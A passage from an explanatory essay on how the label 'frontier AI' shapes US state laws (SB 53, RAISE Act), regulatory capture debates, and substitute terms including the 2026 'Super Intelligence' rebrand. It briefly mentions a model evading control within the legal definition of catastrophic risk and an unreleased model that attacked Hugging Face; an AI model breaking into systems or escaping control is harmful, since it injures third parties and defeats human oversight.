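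The developer of the smaller run could still come under the law, because both states also count later training towards the threshold. This includes fine-tuning and *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A little more than $4 \times 10^{24}$ further operations, about 4% of what the model has already used, would put it over the threshold.

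If a different company did the extra training, though, probably neither company would be a frontier developer, because the definition requires a company to have used that much computing power itself. The first company used $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations and the second only a few per cent of that. Anderljung and colleagues warned about this loophole in 2023, and the two laws seem to leave it open.

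Adding the revenue condition gives five different cases, here with invented companies.

| Company | Training compute | Revenue in the previous year | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retailer that trains its own model | $9.6 \times 10^{25}$ | $50 billion | Outside both laws |
| A start-up with some customers | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | $40 million | Frontier developer |
| A start-up with $3 billion from investors and nothing to sell | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | None | Frontier developer |
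| A start-up that the retailer controls | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | $40 million, plus the retailer's $50 billion | Large frontier developer |
| An established AI company | $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ | $2 billion | Large frontier developer |

The start-up with $3 billion in the bank shows a weakness in the revenue condition, which measures sales rather than resources. A company that can pay for $10^{26}$ operations is not small in any ordinary sense. California's legislature wanted the "large" category to cover "well-resourced" developers, but this one would fall outside it until it had enough revenue.

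The duties depend on the category.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Every frontier developer publishes basic facts about a new model | Yes | Yes |
| Every frontier developer reports critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Large developers publish a safety framework and follow it | Yes | Yes |
| Large developers summarise their risk assessments, including those for internal use | Yes | Yes |
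| Large developers file ownership and contact details and share the regulator's costs | No | Yes |
| Largest civil penalty, for large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company, so a start-up could fit them on one page. A safety framework, in which a large developer describes how it assesses and reduces *catastrophic risk*, takes more work. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The duties are therefore still tied to the sense of "frontier" as dangerous, although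 the definition no longer includes it.

New York's filing requirement is the nearest thing to a licence in either law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement on file. But the statement only identifies the company's owners and contacts. The regulator does not have to judge whether the model is safe, so the requirement resembles registration more than the permission that Howard feared.

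### How many companies qualify

When SB 53 was new, the United States Studies Centre counted only three models over the law's thresholds, from companies such as OpenAI and xAI. That count needs some caution, because the same article describes fines of up to $10 million and a power for the attorney general to adjust the definition, neither of which is in the final law.

It is also out of date, because leading developers have used much more compute since then. Neither law names the companies it applies to, and developers often keep their training compute secret, so any figure for late 2026 is partly guesswork. Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, SpaceX and China's Alibaba all easily pass the revenue test, and most of them have probably trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. That suggests there are between five and a dozen large frontier developers.

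Even California has not finished deciding which companies to regulate. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as its lead writer, came out more than a year after Governor Newsom signed SB 53 and still lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the choices to make as the state puts the law into practice.

### Who gains from the narrow scope

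Defenders reply that the narrow scope is intentional. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to warn the public about the most advanced systems while "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Hochul spoke of "holding the biggest developers accountable", as Davis Polk quotes her. According to a bill analysis from the California Legislature, supporters of SB 53 argued that it would apply only to companies spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Such companies can afford to pay someone to write a safety framework, and in New York they also fund the regulator.

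Complying with these laws costs so little that it seems unlikely to keep out a serious competitor, which in their case answers most of the complaint that regulation protects incumbents. A start-up that crosses the compute threshold has to publish a page of facts, report serious incidents, be truthful about catastrophic risk and protect whistleblowers, but the civil penalties for failing to publish or report don't apply to it. Once its revenue passes $500 million, it needs a framework, and the largest fine for a single violation in California is 0.2% of that amount.

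Ng and LeCun's prediction has therefore not come true in the states, though opponents of regulation may be partly responsible for that. According to an analysis from the California State Assembly, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns". They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. New York also cut its maximum penalties by 90%, from an original $10 million for a first violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

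This history supports the charge of a different kind of capture, in which the industry gets mild rules instead of rules that exclude its rivals. Under both laws, a large developer writes its own framework, and the state can fine the developer for breaking promises it chose to make. The developer may weaken those promises if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic supported SB 53 because it would put in place standards the company already followed, according to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance. OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose the bill, although industry lobby groups did.

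People also move between the companies and policy work. According to the author notes to *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers, Dean Ball, has joined OpenAI. Another writer went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' incident reports. None of this is improper, but it shows how few people have the relevant expertise, and that scarcity was the first route to regulatory capture that Anderljung and colleagues described.

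A more generous reading is that legislators wanted to stop companies from quietly dropping their voluntary promises. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues add that disclosure gives governments evidence for stricter rules later. The text of SB 53 fits both this reading and the charge of capture. The next few years should help show which is right, because a captured legislature would leave the law unchanged even if disclosures supported stricter rules.

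The complaint that most developers escape regulation is harder to answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that critics of SB 1047 expected a fixed compute threshold to eventually cover routine models and miss smaller, more efficient ones with worrying abilities. As algorithms improve, a dangerous skill that first appeared at $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations might later take only half as many. A developer that had trained no larger model would have no duties under either law, so SB 53 would not require it to report a disaster its model caused.

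The legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation might then be necessary. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with Dean Ball, who opposed SB 1047 and supports SB 53, Ball thinks compute thresholds will become outdated and would rather regulate companies than individual models. SB 53's revenue condition is a small step toward regulating companies.

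Defenders can fairly add that developers not covered by the frontier rules are still subject to other laws. Under the terms of both statutes, the frontier duties apply in addition to any others. California, for example, already requires generative AI developers of any size to publish information about their training data. Anderljung and colleagues likewise wanted frontier regulation to be "one part of a broader policy portfolio".

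That defence works only while the other laws exist. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports on a draft House bill that would override state AI laws for three years. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI firms and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state laws. If Congress regulated only the leading companies and cancelled the states' rules for everyone else, frontier regulation would replace broader protection, and the complaint about escape would be right.

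### Amodei's plan and the White House accord

The capture argument returned in 2026 over proposals much stronger than the state laws. In November, Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" outlined federal legislation for frontier developers. They would have to assess their models' risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block a risky training run. A developer would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

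In September, Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk had backed his call for a slowdown. Some chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI that month, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

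Sacks has a point about the power to block training, which is close to the development licence of 2023. The main difference is that a company could go ahead unless the government stopped it. A newcomer might still find it harder than Anthropic would to persuade officials that its training run was safe.

Whether the waiting period would favour the leader depends on how the law defined "frontier". Suppose one company reaches a new level of capability four months before its nearest rival, and the wait is three months. If the law applies to every model at that level, both companies wait and the leader stays four months ahead. If it applies only to a model much stronger than any existing one, the leader waits and the rival doesn't, so the lead shrinks to one month. A leading company trying to capture its regulator would therefore want the first version.

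The Trump administration has its own voluntary commitments from the leading companies, dated 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the companies have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

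Both complaints fit the accord to some extent. It covers only the six signatories, and they choose their own auditors. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning the standards authority that would certify auditors, which would give them some influence over which auditors are available to hire. But a company that hasn't signed can train and sell whatever the law allows, so the accord does little to keep rivals out. At most, signing might improve a company's reputation with officials and customers.

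### Did the word do the narrowing?

The label seems mostly not to have confined regulation to a few firms, because the same threshold was used under different names. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues gave $10^{26}$ operations as an example of a threshold for "frontier AI". President Biden's executive order used the same figure that October for "dual-use foundation models". SB 1047 used it for "covered models", although the bill had "Frontier" in its title, and SB 53 uses it for "frontier models".

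Between its earlier version and the final law, SB 53 stopped covering models below the compute threshold and most companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million. This did not require a change of label. Lobbying and concern about small firms explain the narrower scope better than the label does.

One piece of evidence, however, suggests that the label may have narrowed regulation. The executive order had a second threshold, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. These models are usually too specialised to count as foundation models, so the July 2023 definition and SB 53 both leave them out. The order's term, "dual-use", makes people think of weapons, while "frontier" makes them think of the most advanced general systems. The choice of term may therefore have affected what the drafters remembered to include, though a single case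 can't show that it did.

The European Union offers a better comparison, because its AI Act does not use the word "frontier". The Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American figure. A model with 400 billion parameters would cross this threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens, so both versions of the model in the worked example would be well over it. The class has no revenue condition, so the retailer would have duties in Europe whatever it earned.

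The European rules are also more flexible. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the European Commission can change the threshold, and can add a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on factors such as its test results and number of users. So the class is broader than California's, but it is still small, because few companies can pay for even $10^{25}$ operations. The European rules therefore cover only a few leading developers, though they don't use the label "frontier".

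European regulation still covers smaller developers, because the class is only one part of the AI Act. The Act also bans some practices, such as exploiting the vulnerabilities of elderly or disabled people, and regulates "high-risk" systems whatever their training compute. Whether a narrow category leaves other developers unregulated depends on the rest of the law, not on the category's name.

An agreement with a broad label can also involve only a few firms. Six companies signed the White House accord, whose official subject is "Super Intelligence". The administration uses that term as a name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November 2026.

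The word "frontier" could matter more when legislators revise these laws. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the law's definitions every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether "frontier model" still applies to models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which uses the word in its leading-edge sense. As leading developers use more compute, an official who follows that instruction will tend to recommend a higher threshold. If the legislature then raised it to $10^{27}$ operations, a developer whose only model had used $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ would no longer have any duties under the law, although the model would be as dangerous as before.

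## Whether another word would do better

Some critics conclude that people should drop the term, and Helfrich's paper calls for rejecting it outright. But anyone who wants to discuss the most capable models will still need a name for them, so the advice is only as good as the replacement. A better term would have to meet four requirements:

- It picks out the same models.
- Officials understand it.
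- It carries fewer unwanted suggestions, such as conquest, racing or praise.
- It does not belong to the firms it describes.

No single phrase can mean both "leading-edge" and "dangerous", so anyone who replaces "frontier" first has to decide which meaning they want.

### Six terms for policy audiences

A 2023 guide for people who talk to policymakers about extreme risks from AI compared the terms "frontier AI", "advanced AI", "general-purpose AI", "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), "transformative AI" and "superintelligence". Its author thought "frontier AI" was very helpful for describing the most advanced models at a given time, which were the subject of much policy work then. The author also warned against regulating only those models, because models behind the frontier could become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe and more people could get hold of them.

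One reader told the author that "frontier" made them think of American expansion and colonialism. The remark came before Helfrich, Sanders and Schneier published their criticisms in 2024, so at least one person had made the connection independently of them.

The author also saw evidence that the word appealed to people in Washington, "at least among Democrats", citing John F. Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a bill called the Endless Frontier Act. It probably appeals to Republicans too. Todd Young, a Republican senator, co-sponsored that bill, and in June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* (2026), an executive order on quantum technology. Someone trying to persuade American officials might therefore choose "frontier" for the associations that critics dislike.

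The last remark was that people who used "frontier" might seem more sympathetic to industry than they otherwise would, because the industry had settled on the word.

The author's default was "advanced AI", which is neutral and free of jargon, although speakers would have to explain what they meant by "advanced". "General-purpose AI" and "AGI" were useful for systems that can do many kinds of task, but "AGI" put many people off because it sounded like science fiction. "Transformative AI" was jargon, and experts disagreed about what it meant. One definition required a change as large as the industrial revolution, and another required the world economy to grow ten times faster. The author expected "superintelligence" to do badly with non-specialists because it too sounded like science fiction, but three years later it became the American government's official word for AI.

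Ben Garfinkel of GovAI, who had co-written the May 2023 paper on extreme risks, commented on a draft that he wanted different terms for different purposes. He used "frontier AI" for systems more advanced than nearly all others at the time, "advanced AI" for systems significantly more sophisticated than today's, and "high-risk systems" when sorting systems by the danger they pose. He added that the high-risk group would not exactly match either of the others. This division is sensible and would have prevented much of the confusion that followed when the July 2023 paper included danger in the definition of "frontier".

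### Four candidates

The table scores four substitutes, with "frontier AI" for comparison. The first column uses the leading-edge sense because most official definitions since October 2023 have used it.

| Term | Picks out the same models | Officials understand it | Fewer unwanted suggestions | Independent of the firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Advanced AI | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
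| Highly capable foundation model | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| High-risk system | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |

**"Advanced AI"** avoids the imagery of land and pioneers, and everybody knows the word. But it is still a compliment, so it would not satisfy critics who think "frontier AI" flatters the leading developers. It is also vague. Garfinkel used it for systems that did not exist yet, while another commenter on the same draft treated "advanced AI" and "frontier AI" as one category, the best systems of the day. If two specialists in the same small field understood the phrase so differently, officials are unlikely to agree on its meaning without a definition.

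The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses "advanced" in its title but "frontier" in the heading of its section on releasing models, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". Perhaps the drafters found "advanced" good enough for the general subject but wanted a narrower word for particular models.

**"Highly capable foundation model"** specifies the kind of system more exactly, because it excludes narrow models. The guide suggested that policymakers might find it easier than "frontier", because "foundation models" appeared in the European Union's draft AI Act. That advantage disappeared when the final Act used "general-purpose AI models" instead. The British government also used "foundation model" in the name of its taskforce, but replaced it with "frontier AI" within five months.

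"Highly capable foundation model" does not track the leading edge either, unless someone keeps raising the standard for "highly capable". A model that meets a fixed standard will still meet it after others have overtaken it. Academics at Stanford introduced "foundation model" in 2021, but Microsoft was already using the longer phrase in a policy paper of May 2023. Companies can adopt whatever substitute officials prefer. A government science adviser used "frontier" in 1945, long before an industry body took it as a name.

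**"High-risk system"** could replace "frontier AI" where the label means dangerous rather than leading-edge. It would cover any dangerous model, including a narrow or less advanced one, and leave out a leading model that turned out to be harmless. But someone would have to judge a model's risk before using the term, which was also the main difficulty with the July 2023 definition. The AI Act also already uses "high-risk" for uses such as screening job applicants, so a European official would think of recruitment software before bioweapons.

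"High-risk" carries less praise than "frontier", but it might alarm people about a model that nobody has tested yet. Companies would also be reluctant to apply it to themselves. Google and Microsoft, which helped found the Frontier Model Forum, would probably not have put "high-risk" in its name.

**A bare compute threshold** has no connotations of settlers, races or merit. It is not fully independent of the industry, since the figure of $10^{26}$ operations appeared in the July 2023 paper, which had co-authors from the laboratories. Its main weakness is that it goes out of date. *Concepts in advanced AI governance* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal category that stops matching the purpose of the law, and gives American export controls as an example. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of "high-performance computers", with an initial threshold of 195 million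 theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept improving, and officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The controls still became less and less effective at keeping computing power from America's adversaries.

Training compute could outgrow a fixed threshold even faster. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at the amount the leading developers use, and their compute then quadruples every year. After three years they use $4^3 = 64$ times as much, and a developer using one sixty-fourth of their compute still counts as a leader. Garfinkel had a different worry about such thresholds. He was wary of language that implies an identifiable point at which the risk becomes catastrophic, and an unexplained number could easily give that impression.

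A threshold would also be awkward as a name. "Models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations" is too long for the title of a summit, so people would soon invent something shorter. This hardly matters in a statute, because a bill can call them "covered models", as California's SB 1047 did, and define the term. If a statute leaves a term undefined, a court may read it by its ordinary meaning, which *Concepts in advanced AI governance* warns may not be what experts mean by "frontier AI" or "advanced AI".

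For speech and journalism, "the most capable AI models" is plainer than any of these terms. It expresses the leading-edge sense directly, officials will understand it, and nobody owns it. It still ranks the leading developers above everybody else, but so does any accurate description of the group. Its main drawback is inconvenience, since "frontier developer" becomes "developer of the most capable models", and people who use the phrase often will shorten it.

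### Naming the system and the harm

*Specific Terms for Specific Risks* (Williams and Winters, 2025) argues that a law should avoid broad labels altogether and instead name a type of technology, a setting in which people use it, or a harm. Kara Williams works at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Ben Winters at the Consumer Federation of America, both American advocacy groups. They call "AI" a marketing term and don't discuss "frontier", but their argument also applies to "frontier AI", because that label names neither a setting nor a harm.

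They list about two dozen kinds of product that people call AI, from companion chatbots and rental pricing algorithms to licence plate readers and spam filters. They suggest "automated systems" if lawmakers need a general term for all of these. No sensible rule could cover the whole list, just as nobody would regulate children's bicycles and commercial airliners the same way because both are vehicles. None of the "AI bills" from that year's legislative session tried to regulate everything on the list.

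Williams and Winters think the vagueness of "AI" makes regulation harder to pass. When a bill is about "AI", opponents can present it as a vote on technological progress, and legislators worry that a rule about one product will prevent a cure for cancer. Williams and Winters think this helps the companies, which carry on without rules. A bill about a specific harm is harder to attack in this way. Their examples are a ban on making or distributing sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, a requirement to test automated decision systems for accuracy and bias before selling them, and a ban on chatbots conducting therapy.

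This is good advice when people know what the harm is, and all three examples concern harms that were already happening. The advice would also suit most of the cases in the open letter about the Bletchley summit, such as dismissal by algorithm. A law that named the design of toxic chemicals would also cover the drug-discovery system that the July 2023 definition left out.

A rule that covers only a known product in a known setting is less helpful for a general model whose abilities nobody has discovered yet, because it would come too late. For example, the unreleased OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had no customers and no commercial setting that lawmakers could have specified. They could have specified the harm instead, and breaking into computers is already a crime, but criminal law mostly applies after the damage is done.

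Lawmakers can combine a broad category of developers with a short list of catastrophic harms, as California did in SB 53. Listing specific harms therefore works better alongside a category of leading models than as a replacement for it.

### "Super Intelligence" by order

The US government has since tried to replace the term "AI", though not "frontier". On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI". Under the order, as quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the executive branch "will not acknowledge the usage of" the old terms "in any applicable setting". Politico described the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super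 Intelligence’* (2026).

The order changed the wording of new letters, websites, reports and policy documents. It did not change existing statutes, regulations, contracts or grants, as the law firm Wiley Rein (2026) explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*. It defined Super Intelligence with the existing legal definition of AI, a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. Under that definition, a spam filter seems to count as Super Intelligence.

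The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress can put one into law. Until it does, Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, expects organisations to have to work with two terms, "SI" in federal documents and "AI" in statutes, state laws and contracts.

Federal agencies are still using both "Super Intelligence" and "AI". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that officials were mostly complying with the order to switch terms. But a State Department page about its "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" also uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", and half of the 12 Office of Science projects it listed have "AI" in their descriptions. This doesn't necessarily break the order, which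 sets no deadline for finishing the switch.

The next day, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, objected by ordering state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government called it. Carrasco (2026) reported in *Gavin Newsom desafía a Trump* that Newsom argued a new name neither reduces the technology's risks nor improves its regulation. So far he has been right about the federal order, which changed no legal duty. Trump has called people who still use the older term "the enemy".

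Another problem with the new name is that people in the field already used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly everything. Six days before the order, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed banning it, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described it as "one type of AI". Under the administration's usage, a ban on super intelligence would also cover ordinary AI such as spam filters.

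"Super Intelligence" is a poor substitute for "frontier AI" by the four requirements. It covers far too many systems, confuses officials and is more openly flattering to the technology than "frontier" is. Its one advantage is that the government imposed it, although laboratories were using the word years earlier.

People kept using "frontier" after the change because they still needed a word for the leading models. The order refers to "today's frontier systems" when it explains why the old name is out of date. Giella reports that Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted on 1 December that Congress would use "SI" only for "a frontier large language model" at or near superintelligence. A campaign to retire "frontier" would have less power than a president has over his own agencies, because it would have to persuade companies, researchers and foreign governments one at a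 time. The word would also stay in the laws of California and New York until their legislatures amended them.
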